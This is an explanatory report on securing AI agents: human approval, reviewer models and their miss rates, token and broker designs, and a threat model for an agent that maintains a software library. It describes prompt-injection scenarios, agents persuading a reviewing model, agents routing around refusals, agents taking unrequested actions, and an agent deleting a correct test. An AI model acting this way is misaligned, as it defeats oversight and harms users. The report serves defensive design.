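Despite this, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These measures would miss security holes that nobody has noticed and code that becomes hard to maintain later. Reviewers who approve without comment may also have read the code carefully. The company was unusually keen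 on AI and did not limit spending on it, so its figures may not apply to an ordinary insurer.

Whether a change gets human review seems to depend more on the volume of work than on whether AI wrote it. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for open-source AI projects. Humans reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests from heavily automated contributors, termed "fleet operators" in the paper, down from about half in early 2024.

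### NIST's warning

In August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST warned firms against relying too heavily on human approval. NIST's *Back to the Future* draws on public comments about an earlier NIST paper on agent identity, and treats approval and shared credentials as parts of one problem. If an agent shares a user's login, asking the user to approve its actions seems to fix the log, because the log then records the user's decision.

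The repair fails if Priya clicks "allow" by reflex. NIST compares this "consent fatigue" to a known weakness of phone login prompts: people who receive enough of them eventually approve one they shouldn't. The log would list Priya as having authorized an action she never considered, which could be worse for her than having no record. NIST also warns that an agent's requests for help can turn into requests for passwords, which would lead back to shared credentials.

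NIST mentions one remedy that AI companies are developing, called "flight plans", in which the user approves a course of action in advance and sees fewer prompts along the way. ITmedia says NIST also recommends stopping the agent automatically when it leaves the plan. NIST's post doesn't recommend this, but a plan does little to limit an agent that can leave it unnoticed.

For Priya's task, the plan might allow the agent to search water-damage claims, read the attached documents and send each late contractor one reminder. Any other action would stop the run. Priya would read one short plan instead of a hundred prompts, and the firm's systems would monitor the agent's actions.

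In Yan's experiment, another 35 participants set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The assistant then attempted seven actions that its task didn't call for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants who set rules blocked about 40% of these actions, while those who reviewed each action separately blocked about 60%.

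The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant tried to act. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The system blocked all 31 attempts at actions they had set to "never".

Yan added some of these participants after random assignment ended, so the size of the gap is less certain than it looks. The rules also covered whole categories, whereas a flight plan covers one task. For an assistant that books travel, the rule "Never spend money" is hard to accept, but Priya loses nothing by ruling out payments while an agent is getting repair estimates.

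### How a second model reviews actions

A firm can also have another language model check each proposed action before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode works this way:

1. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check.
2. For riskier actions, the reviewing model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If it decides to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons through it before making a final decision.
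4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with an explanation, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because Anthropic found that the agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also doesn't see the emails and web pages that the agent has read, so instructions planted there can't reach it directly. But without them, it may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up a claim number or made it up.

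Adding the double check to the quick decision cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% for agents working for Anthropic's staff. The share of harmful actions that the reviewing model misses depends heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much harder test than Anthropic's, built from deliberately ambiguous requests.

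| Harmful actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after improvements (Anthropic) | 7% |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios (Machine Heart) | 81% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent that nobody is attacking, because it comes from real behaviour. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The model has to infer what the user agreed to from the user's messages, which is much harder when they are ambiguous. This helps explain the 81%.

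Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result agrees with the experiment with testers, but it is weaker evidence because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Even a good reviewing model will mostly raise false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose the firm's agents make 100,000 calls to its systems, of which 10 are harmful. The model catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless calls, or about 500.

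| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 500 | 99,490 | 99,990 |
| Total | 508 | 99,492 | 100,000 |

Only 8 of the 508 flags, or 1.6%, are on harmful calls. Harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one, so even a small error rate on harmless calls produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Catching all 10 harmful calls would raise the share of correct flags only to about 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate on harmless calls to 0.05% would instead raise it to about 14%.

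The flags are still useful. At two minutes each, a person could examine all 508 in 17 hours, while examining every call would take over 3,300 hours. But after a few hundred false alarms, that person will expect the next flag to be false too.

In another group in Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the assistant's actions and sent all seven unrequested ones to the participants for a decision. The participants approved 46% of them. If Priya approved the actions behind the 8 real flags at the same rate, she would stop about four, fewer than the model would have stopped by blocking them itself.

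The firm could let the model block calls without asking anyone, but it would wrongly block about 500 calls. Many of these blocks would do little harm, because the agent can often find another way to do the job. Cursor, which uses a similar reviewer, says that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Wrongly blocking an emergency repair would hurt a customer more, so the firm might have a person review blocks of that kind. Either way, two harmful calls get through unflagged, and only limits on what the agents can do will limit the damage from those.

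### Which decisions should reach a person?

Human approval makes most sense for actions that are few, hard to reverse and easy to describe. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents looked irreversible. At that rate, the fifty agents' 30,000 actions an hour would produce 240 approval requests, enough to occupy eight full-time reviewers if each request took two minutes. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and most emails don't need a two-minute review. Priya's firm would need a shorter list of actions that require approval, perhaps large payments, deletions of claims and messages to many customers at once.

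The firm's staff should write the list of actions that need approval. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a summary of US National Security Agency guidance by the software vendor Permit.io, says that designers and operators must decide where an agent needs approval and must not leave the choice to the agent. The guidance's examples of actions that need approval include system resets and the deletion of critical records or audit logs. An agent that mistakes a live system for a test copy would see no reason to ask for approval before taking these actions.

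The wording of a request also matters. Almost anyone could answer "Permanently delete the live customer database and its backups?", whereas "Run `volumeDelete`?" gives an approver very little information. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, including the recipient or amount, and those who decided on every action stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones. Anthropic's testers, who saw commands, stopped 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to credit the wording alone. For example, Yan's participants had little time to form a habit of approving, because each made only 18 decisions and had reason to refuse seven of the actions.

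A refusal must also stop the agent from doing the same thing another way. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. If Priya refuses to let an agent delete a claim, the claims system should reject the deletion however the agent requests it.

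## Which access designs limit the damage, and how well do they work?

If the claims system is to reject a deletion however the agent requests it, the check has to sit outside the agent. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose judging access designs on the assumption that an attacker controls everything the model writes. They set five goals:

1. **Limited authority.** A hijacked agent can't do more than someone explicitly delegated to it.
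2. **Narrowing.** An agent that passes on work can pass on the same rights or fewer, but never more.
3. **Theft resistance.** A thief can't use a stolen credential away from the program that received it.
4. **Prompt revocation.** The firm can quickly withdraw a compromised agent's authority.
5. **Attribution.** The firm can trace every privileged action to a chain of delegation.

An agent could satisfy all five and still do something Priya didn't want.

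### Short-lived tokens for one task

Token exchange lets the firm give Priya's agent a token for the task at hand. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan criticizes the usual practice of giving an agent every credential its role might need at setup. He argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however cleverly it reasons. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* similarly recommends credentials that expire automatically.

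Suppose the token covers only claim 4417 and lasts ten minutes. A hijacked agent can't use it to open other claims, and a thief has at most ten minutes to use it. However, this design sends more requests to the firm's authorization server, and a task that takes longer than ten minutes needs a new token. An agent taking 600 actions an hour can still take 100 before the token expires, and malware on its machine may be able to request another token.

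A token can be only as narrow as the scopes a service offers. According to *OAuthHub* (2026), Slack's add-on for Google Drive needs to create files and change who can see them, but it requests permission to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's Drive files. Google's scopes are too coarse for many apps to request only what they use.

Finer scopes don't always produce one narrowest choice. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines tasks that have two minimal permissions, neither of which includes the other. For example, an agent that needs one date from claim 4417 could read either that whole claim or only the dates on every claim, and someone has to decide which exposes less.

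### Tokens that each holder can narrow

Macaroons are access tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message to produce a short code. Working out the key from the code is impractical.

The issuer has a secret key k and computes the first code from the token's identifier:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

Suppose the search sub-agent holds this token and wants the document reader to have less access. It adds the restriction "documents only" and uses the old code as the key for a new one:

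s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "documents only")

It passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself. The service knows k, so it can repeat both calculations and compare the result with s₁. If the document reader deletes the restriction, it needs s₀ to make the token valid again, but it can't compute s₀ from s₁.

This narrows access as intended, which limits what a hijacked document reader can do. But the search sub-agent still has its own broader token, and an attacker who hijacks that sub-agent can make it pass the token on without narrowing it. An ordinary macaroon also works for anyone who copies it. Every service that checks macaroons this way needs access to the issuer's secret or has to query a system that has it.

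### Tokens tied to one machine

Mutual TLS and DPoP make a stolen token useless without the matching private key. TLS is the encryption that protects web traffic. With mutual TLS, the agent's program presents a certificate when it connects and proves that it holds the certificate's private key. The token contains a fingerprint of that certificate, so the service rejects the token on any connection made without that certificate.

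With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the program signs a short statement of each request's web address, type and time. The service checks the signature against a key fingerprint in the token.

If Salesforce had required either method for Drift's tokens in 2025, the thieves would also have needed Drift's private keys. They might have obtained those too, since they had reached Drift's cloud environment.

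Neither method restrains a hijacked agent on its usual machine, and malware there may be able to sign requests without copying the key. When Dantuluri and Sundi let an attacker present the victim's workload identity, the stolen token worked. The protection therefore depends on how reliably the system checks which program is making the request. Every service also has to support the method, and the firm has more keys to protect and replace.

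### A broker that keeps the key

A broker holds the service's credential and makes calls for the agent, so the agent has no service key to leak. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built one that works as follows:

1. The agent submits a plan listing the tool calls it wants to make.
2. MiniScope calculates the least costly set of permissions that covers every call, treating broader permissions as more sensitive.
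3. The user approves any permission that she hasn't already granted.
4. The agent makes each call with a session token that is useless at the service itself.
5. MiniScope checks the call against the granted permissions and forwards it with the user's real credential.

In one example, a user asks an agent to read her email, and a planted message tells the agent to delete something. The agent revises its plan to include the deletion, so MiniScope has to ask the user for permission, and she refuses. This defense works only if she notices the request is odd.

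Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. For tasks that used several applications, it raised the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, excluding the time users spend deciding. Having a language model choose permissions took 20.5 seconds. The 2025 commercial models tested found the minimal set of permissions only 70% to 83% of the time.

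They also compared the permissions that real ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with those their functions needed, and found six connectors that requested too many. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only read functions, but it requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. These results are from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

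A broker concentrates risk, because anyone who breaks into it may get every user's credentials, and agents can't work when it fails. It also can't distinguish a legitimate call from a harmful one if both need the same permission. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that changes a call's arguments but stays within a granted permission.

### A policy check at each tool call

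A policy check can examine those arguments. It might let an agent send a reminder only to the contractor named on the claim, even though the underlying permission allows messages to anyone.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several places to apply least privilege. A firm can control which tools the agent sees, whether it may use a tool at the current step, which arguments it may supply, how much of the result returns to the model, and what a sub-agent receives. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited limit the available tools but don't authorize each call by default, so developers have to add that check.

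One of the 39 papers reviewed in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that a strict policy check called Open Agent Passport cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero. This result assumes that the attacker can't compromise the check itself.

Rules that people write for real systems are often much weaker. Rashidi also describes ShellSieve, which tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands taken from GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. To prevent file deletion, a list of forbidden commands has to include every way to delete a file, whereas a list of permitted operations can leave deletion out. However, someone has to write the permitted list and update it whenever the tools or tasks change.

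### Separating untrusted text from the choice of actions

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, prevents text in an email from adding steps to the agent's plan. One language model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a small program. A second model reads the emails and turns them into structured values, such as a date or an amount. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks tool calls against policies (Zhou and Zhang, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026).

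One design uses a model to write the plan without seeing the email, and a separate model to read the email with no ability to change the plan. If a stranger's email says "forward the claims list", that instruction can't change the plan. This is much more reliable than training a model to ignore such instructions.

The stranger can still supply a false date or amount. Zhu and colleagues also object that the planning model may make its own mistakes, so CaMeL can't guarantee that the plan is right. The design suits tasks whose steps are clear beforehand. If Priya tells the agent to do whatever a customer's email asks, the plan can't be complete until something has read the email.

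*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents. Before the agent sees any text from the code repository, CapScope predicts which rights the task will need and limits the whole task to those rights. Sub-agents derive their rights from the same limit. The agent can change its plan as it reads, but nothing it reads can raise the limit. If the prediction is too generous, the limit gives little protection.

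### One refund through a combined design

Suppose a customer emails to complain that he paid the £250 excess (his share of the repair bill) twice on claim 4417. Priya tells her agent to find the duplicate payment and refund it to the card he used.

1. The planning model sees only Priya's instruction. Its plan is to read the customer's email, find the matching payment and refund it to the original card.
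2. The authorization server issues a ten-minute token that names Priya and the agent. It permits reading the payments and emails on claim 4417 and making one refund of up to £250, and it works only with a key on the agent's machine.
3. The agent gives its document reader a narrower token that permits reading the email and nothing else.
4. The document reader returns the date and amount of the disputed payment. The email also asks the firm to send the money to a new bank account, but the plan has no place for an account number.
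5. The agent asks the broker for the refund. The broker checks the token, the proof that the agent holds the key, and whether anyone has revoked the grant. It then applies the firm's policy on the amount, the destination and earlier refunds.
6. The broker sends the refund using the payment company's key, which the agent never sees, and records the chain from Priya to the agent.

One design can stop an attack that gets past another. The policy check would still reject the new bank account if a planted instruction got into the plan, and a thief who copied the token would also need the machine's key to use it.

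The combination can fail even if every component works correctly. Zhou and Zhang warn that a restriction may disappear when one system translates it for another. Here, the authorization server might reduce "one refund of up to £250 on claim 4417" to `refunds:create`. The payment service would then correctly accept a valid token that allows far more than Priya approved. To prevent this, the credentials and checks together must allow only effects that the approved policy allows.

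Timeouts can also cause duplicate refunds. If the payment company makes a refund but its reply gets lost, the agent may try again. Giving both attempts the same identifier lets the company recognize the duplicate. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its approach after a timeout, for example by splitting one request into two, and the new requests won't share the old identifier.

The broker can prevent duplicate refunds by reserving the single permitted refund before it sends any request. It checks and reserves in one indivisible step, so two sub-agents can't both claim the refund. It then blocks further attempts until it has the result of the first. An honest customer may have to wait while someone asks the payment company whether the refund went through.

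### How did a combined design perform?

To test what developers get by default, Dantuluri and Sundi first built a runtime that shared one broad token among agents and let the model decide what was allowed. It failed against all four of their threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra rights through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent.

They then ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization rules in the MCP specification. They found none of the eight protections they were looking for in the three frameworks, and some of them in MCP. They also checked nine standards and token formats against the same list, and none provided all eight protections alone. They rate MCP's support for key rotation and revocation inconsistently, as partial in one table and absent in another.

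Finally, they wrote a broker of about 160 lines of code that combines workload identity, narrowing tokens, short lifetimes and a check at each call. It blocked all four threats. The table compares their other tests with the five goals.

| Goal | Result | Limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | A compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, against all 8,100 with a shared token | The small number reflects the small tasks in the simulation |
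| Narrowing | Attempts to remove or widen restrictions failed | The attacks were the authors' own |
| Theft resistance | The broker rejected a replayed token | The token worked with the victim's workload identity |
| Prompt revocation | The broker rejected a token derived from a revoked one | The test didn't measure how fast revocation spreads between systems |
| Attribution | The broker logged the delegation chain | None of the 11 direct attacks targeted the log |

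The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens that the researchers tried. This is reassuring about the implementation but not surprising, because guessing a valid HMAC at random is practically impossible. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, so the main burden would be running the broker and the identity system.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. They tested the broker in a simulation without a live model. Their results show that the components can work together, but not how often it would block legitimate work at a firm like Priya's.

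Many real systems lack much simpler protections. The paper cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% exposed tools without any authentication. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### Revoking one delegation

Revocation gets complicated when agents share helpers. Suppose Priya's claims agent and a colleague's billing agent use the same document reader. If Priya cancels her agent's delegation, the reader should stop working for her agent but keep working for the billing agent.

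Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as arrows in a diagram that starts from trusted sources of authority. After someone revokes an arrow, an agent keeps its authority if an unbroken path still leads to it. The agents that should lose authority are therefore:

agents reachable before the revocation − agents reachable after it

Simpler methods revoke too much or too little. Revoking everything downstream of the cancelled delegation also cuts off the shared document reader, while revoking only the agents inside one organization misses sub-agents that another organization runs.

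Liu and colleagues compared these methods on 1,960 withdrawals in simulated workflows. In 320 cases, a shared agent had another valid source of authority.

| Method | Withdrawals handled exactly | Shared agents preserved |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | 320 of 320 |
| Revoke everything downstream | 35.7% | 0 of 320 |
| Revoke only within one organization | 49.0% | Not reported |

VERA's perfect score is partly circular, because the researchers used its rule to determine the correct answers. They also used their own workflows and ran the same 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. The useful finding is that the simpler methods do badly when agents share helpers.

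A system can also go wrong when several people revoke approval at the same time. If Priya and her colleague both cancel, a system that processes each cancellation separately may leave the document reader authorized, because each time the other person's approval still appears valid. It has to process both together. If an attacker has hijacked the document reader itself, the firm should revoke all of the reader's authority, because VERA's rule would let it keep working for the billing agent.

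VERA calculates who should lose access but doesn't deliver the news. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for the operations an agent can complete in the meantime:

operations = rate × (token lifetime + delivery delay)

With five-minute tokens and a one-minute delay, one agent taking 600 actions an hour could complete 60 more after revocation, and fifty agents could complete 3,000. Revocation also can't recall a request that a service has already received. Zhou and Zhang note that the firm would have to ask the service to cancel it, and that some services can't.

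### The designs against five threats

The ratings in this table are based on how each design works rather than on a head-to-head test. Rashidi found that none of the isolation or access-control papers in his review compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark.

| Design | Injected instructions | Stolen tokens | Agent error | Malicious packages | Excessive speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived task token | Limits reach to the task | Thief has little time | Limits reach to the task | Malware may request new tokens | Limits time, not rate |
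| Narrowing token (macaroon) | Limits sub-agents | Thief gets only the narrowed rights | Limits sub-agents | Malware gets only the rights it finds | Little effect |
| Machine-bound token (DPoP, mutual TLS) | No effect | Strong protection | No effect | Malware can still act from the machine | No effect |
| Broker | Blocks calls outside the grant | Agent has no service key to steal | Blocks calls outside the grant | Malware can't take the key but can request calls | Can pause or cap all agents |
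| Policy check at each call | Blocks forbidden arguments | Helps only if the thief's calls pass through it | Blocks forbidden arguments | Helps only if malware's calls pass through it | Can cap the number of actions |
| Separation of text and plan (CaMeL) | Stops text from adding steps | No effect | Planning mistakes remain | No effect on code already running | No effect |

Malicious packages are the biggest gap in these designs. Their code runs beside the agent and doesn't have to use the agent's tools, so it can bypass a policy check or CaMeL's interpreter. The firm still needs registry defences, a sandbox that blocks access to other credentials, and limits on outgoing connections. Without those limits, malware could bypass the broker and send data directly to an attacker.

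### Harm inside the granted scope

Suppose the customer with the £250 complaint is lying. His two payments were for two separate claims, and a clerk recorded both under claim 4417. The agent finds two identical payments and requests a refund of one. The amount is right, the money goes to the original card, and the token is valid, so every check passes and the firm loses £250. A better token format wouldn't help, because Priya authorized this refund.

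An honest agent can also do things that its rights allow but its user didn't want. Rashidi describes a test of coding agents over about 7,500 runs on harmless tasks. When the prompt stated what the agent was authorized to do, Claude Code took no unrequested actions. When researchers removed that statement, the rate of unrequested actions rose to 17.1%. Stating an agent's limits in the prompt therefore seems worthwhile, but it doesn't enforce them. None of the access-control papers in the review addressed this problem.

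Access designs can still cap the loss. If the firm issues at most 40 refund tokens a day, each good for one refund of up to £250, then wrong refunds made with those tokens can't cost more than £10,000 a day. The firm can decide whether it can afford that, and can require human approval for refunds above a certain amount. With an unrestricted payment key, the loss could reach the full account balance.

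### Do narrow rights make agents too limited?

The objection to narrow rights is that they restrict an agent's ability to find its own way through a task, which is why people use agents. If a repair estimate is in a folder that the token doesn't cover, the agent has to stop and ask. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* accepts that flexibility is much of an agent's value, but says it tempts developers to provide broad tools and credentials from the start. Zhu and colleagues write that rules set in advance rarely cover everything and often make agents less useful.

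Letting the agent ask for more permissions during the task solves this but takes up the user's attention. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use with MiniScope, simulated users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose fairly coarse permissions to limit approval fatigue.

The strongest evidence that access can be limited without stopping agents from doing their work comes from *SkillScope* (2026), which looks for actions in an agent's skills that go beyond what the user's task needs. It found such actions in 6,590 of 68,312 real skills, or just under 10%. Restricting them cut the number of excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agents could still complete their legitimate tasks. But removing unneeded actions from a prepared skill is easier than predicting what an agent will need for a new task.

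Zhou and Zhang argue that the choice of plan matters as much as the choice of permissions. For example, an agent might analyse claims on the firm's own computers or upload them to an outside service. A system that grants only the permissions the upload plan needs can still disclose claims unnecessarily. They suggest that the agent should first look for a plan that does the job well enough with the permissions it already has, and request more only if it finds none.

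One proposal is to approve the agent's work in stages. The agent first gets limited rights to explore, uses what it learns to choose a plan, and then requests any extra rights the plan needs. This would reduce guesswork about which rights the task requires, although exploring can expose sensitive records.

The dispute is hard to settle because most tests count blocked attacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends also measuring delays, the burden on users and how often a system refuses legitimate actions. A firm could run a month's real tasks on a test copy of its systems, once with broad rights and once with narrow rights, then compare how many tasks the agent finished and how often it had to ask for permission.

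The case for narrow rights is strong for refunds because the firm knows in advance what a refund requires. But when an agent investigates possible fraud across hundreds of claims, nobody knows at the start which records will matter. The firm could let that agent read widely but not make payments, delete anything or send information outside the firm. The agent could then follow unexpected leads, and Priya would decide what to do about its findings.

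## What does a revised threat model look like for one deployment?

Unlike an agent that investigates fraud, an agent that maintains software for other companies has to send its work outside the firm. Suppose Priya's firm publishes `claimlink`, a free library that 400 repair companies use to send estimates to the claims system. Marek, an engineer, maintains it with an agent's help. When anyone files a public bug report, a new copy of the agent reads it, installs the packages it needs to reproduce the fault, edits the library, starts a build and publishes a release. Up to twenty copies run at once, often overnight, and another copy of the same model reviews each change. Marek got this working in an afternoon by giving the agent his own GitHub token.

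Marek, `claimlink` and all the sums of money below are imaginary.

### What the firm has to protect

The firm's assets are the published releases, the source code and its build instructions, Marek's GitHub account, the other keys on the agent's machine, and the logs. The releases matter most because the 400 companies install them automatically, so one bad release can harm all of them.

| Principal | Credential | What it allows |
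|---|---|---|
| Marek | Password and second login factor | Everything in the code repository, plus the library's settings on npm |
| Agent (every copy) | Marek's GitHub token, valid for 90 days | Read and change code, answer bug reports, start builds, approve changes |
| Agent (every copy) | Key for the AI model | Run the model at the firm's expense |
| Build job | Short-lived identity that npm exchanges for a publishing credential | Publish a release |
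| Strangers who report bugs | Their own GitHub accounts | Write text that the agent reads |
| Authors of other packages | Their own npm accounts | Supply code that runs on the agent's machine |

The agent has no npm credential, but it can still publish because any change to the library's main copy starts a release build, and npm accepts releases from that build.

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Current check |
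|---|---|---|
| Bug tracker to agent | Strangers' text | None |
| npm to the agent's machine | Packages and their dependencies | npm blocks install scripts, but the agent can allow them |
| Agent's machine to code repository | Changed code | A valid token, the library's tests and a review by another copy |
| Code repository to build job | Code and build instructions | None |
| Build job to npm | The release | The job comes from the right repository |

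Marek also has to write down what the firm trusts. It trusts GitHub, npm and the model's supplier not to attack it. It doesn't trust the agent to distinguish a bug report from an instruction, and it doesn't assume a package is safe because its name is familiar.

### Five scenarios

An outsider can attack through text that the agent reads. For example, a stranger reports that estimates sometimes fail to send and includes a "diagnostic helper" to add to the library. The agent adds the helper, which sends the repair companies' passwords to the stranger. The tests check only whether estimates arrive, so they pass and the release goes out.

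The agent installs a package to reproduce a fault with scanned estimates, but an attacker hijacked that package forty minutes earlier. Its code copies Marek's token and every other key on the machine, and the attacker uses the token to release a malicious version of `claimlink`.

**An honest error.** While fixing a rounding fault, the agent decides that a failing test is out of date and deletes it. The test was correct. The new version sends amounts in pence where the claims system expects pounds, so a £450 repair arrives as £45,000.

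**A stolen token.** The agent posts an error log in a public bug report, and the log includes Marek's token. A thief finds the token on a Saturday night and uses it to publish a release, which GitHub records under Marek's name.

**A fault shared by many copies.** Several companies report that `claimlink` won't connect when a certificate has expired. The model tends to fix such faults by switching off the certificate check, so the library no longer confirms that it is talking to the real claims system. Different copies of the model do this in different parts of the code, and the copies reviewing the code don't flag the changes. Anyone who can intercept the traffic can now read customers' bank details.

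| Scenario | Old assumption that fails | First control that could stop it | How the firm would notice | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's text | The credential holder can tell an instruction from information | Marek approves each report before a copy starts work on it | A release makes a new outgoing connection | He misses a harmful step, or the agent finds planted text elsewhere |
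| Malicious package | A person installs software slowly enough to think about it | An approved mirror that holds back new releases for a day | The agent's machine contacts an unfamiliar address | Nobody detects the malware within a day |
| Honest error | Others can step in before much happens | Release tests that the agent can't edit | Estimates arrive at 100 times their usual size | Errors that no test covers |
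| Stolen token | The log identifies who decided | A broker that keeps the token away from the agent | GitHub records the token's use from an unfamiliar machine | A thief breaks into the broker |
| Shared fault | Two approvers decide independently | A fixed rule that rejects code without certificate checks | An engineer comparing a month's changes finds the same edit in many of them | Faults for which nobody has written a rule |

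A stranger can file a harmless bug report, wait for Marek to approve it, and then edit the text, so the agent should receive the version that Marek read.

### Which scenario comes first?

The firm can rank the scenarios by expected yearly loss, which is the number of times a year it expects each scenario to happen multiplied by what it costs each time.

| Scenario | Expected times a year | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss |
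|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's text | 0.10 | £1,000,000 | £100,000 |
| Malicious package | 0.05 | £1,600,000 | £80,000 |
| Honest error | 2 | £15,000 | £30,000 |
| Stolen token | 0.02 | £1,000,000 | £20,000 |
| Shared fault | 0.02 | £750,000 | £15,000 |

The malicious package costs more than the outsider's text because it also steals the machine's other keys, which adds £600,000 to the £1,000,000 cost of a poisoned release.

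A firm that cares most about its worst-case loss would put the malicious package first, and one that wants fewer interruptions would start with honest errors. The order also depends on guesses. A 10% yearly chance for the outsider's text corresponds to about one serious attempt a week, each with an independent 0.2% chance of success. With fewer than about 40 attempts a year, the malicious package would move to the top. Nobody has good data on how often strangers try this, so the firm should check whether its first choice of defence would stay the same if each estimate were halved or doubled.

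The losses depend on how many companies install a poisoned release before Marek withdraws it. Withdrawing it within one hour rather than eight would reduce those losses, but would do little about keys that a thief had already copied.

### Taking away the right to publish

Three of the five scenarios end with a malicious release, so the firm no longer lets the agent publish. SC Media's summary of a third-quarter 2026 incident roundup, produced with OWASP, also lists controlled publishing permissions as a recommendation.

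Marek can't do this by deleting a publishing credential, because the agent doesn't have one. He has to make four changes:

1. The agent gets its own GitHub identity. With Marek's token it could approve its own changes as him.
2. It may edit only a working copy of the library. Marek alone can move changes into the main copy.
3. A change to the main copy no longer starts a release. The build job stages the release on npm, and Marek approves it there.
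4. The agent can't edit the release instructions, and its builds share no cache with release builds.

The third change works only if the agent can't give Marek's approval for him. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of iProov says that a password or passkey alone doesn't show whether a person or an agent authorized something. His company, which sells face verification, has released software that requires a live face. A physical security key that Marek must touch would be cheaper, though he might touch it by reflex.

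How much the firm gains depends on how many bad releases Marek catches. The table uses two rates from the studies of human approval. Yan's participants stopped about 60% of unrequested actions, and Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Neither study involved an engineer reviewing his own library, so these rates are only illustrations.

| Scenario | Agent can publish | Marek catches 60% | Marek catches 13.6% |
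|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's text | £100,000 | £40,000 | £86,400 |
| Malicious package | £80,000 | £50,000 | £73,200 |
| Honest error | £30,000 | £12,000 | £25,900 |
| Stolen token | £20,000 | £8,000 | £17,300 |
| Shared fault | £15,000 | £6,000 | £13,000 |
| Total | £245,000 | £116,000 | £215,800 |

A careful review cuts the expected loss by just over half, while a careless one cuts it by about 12%. If Marek catches more than 40% of bad releases, the malicious package becomes the biggest risk. His review can stop the poisoned release, but only after the package has run and taken the other keys. The firm should therefore buy the mirror next, or a sandbox that keeps those keys off the agent's machine.

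The nature of the stolen-token threat changes most. A thief with the agent's new token can propose a change, which any member of the public can also do. The shared fault may also become easier to spot, because Marek can see twenty similar edits side by side before any goes out.

Ten releases a week at twenty minutes each would take Marek over three hours, and he would probably start to skim. One weekly release would get more of his attention, but a repair company might then wait six days for a security fix. He could keep a faster route for urgent fixes, as long as he, not the agent, decides what is urgent.

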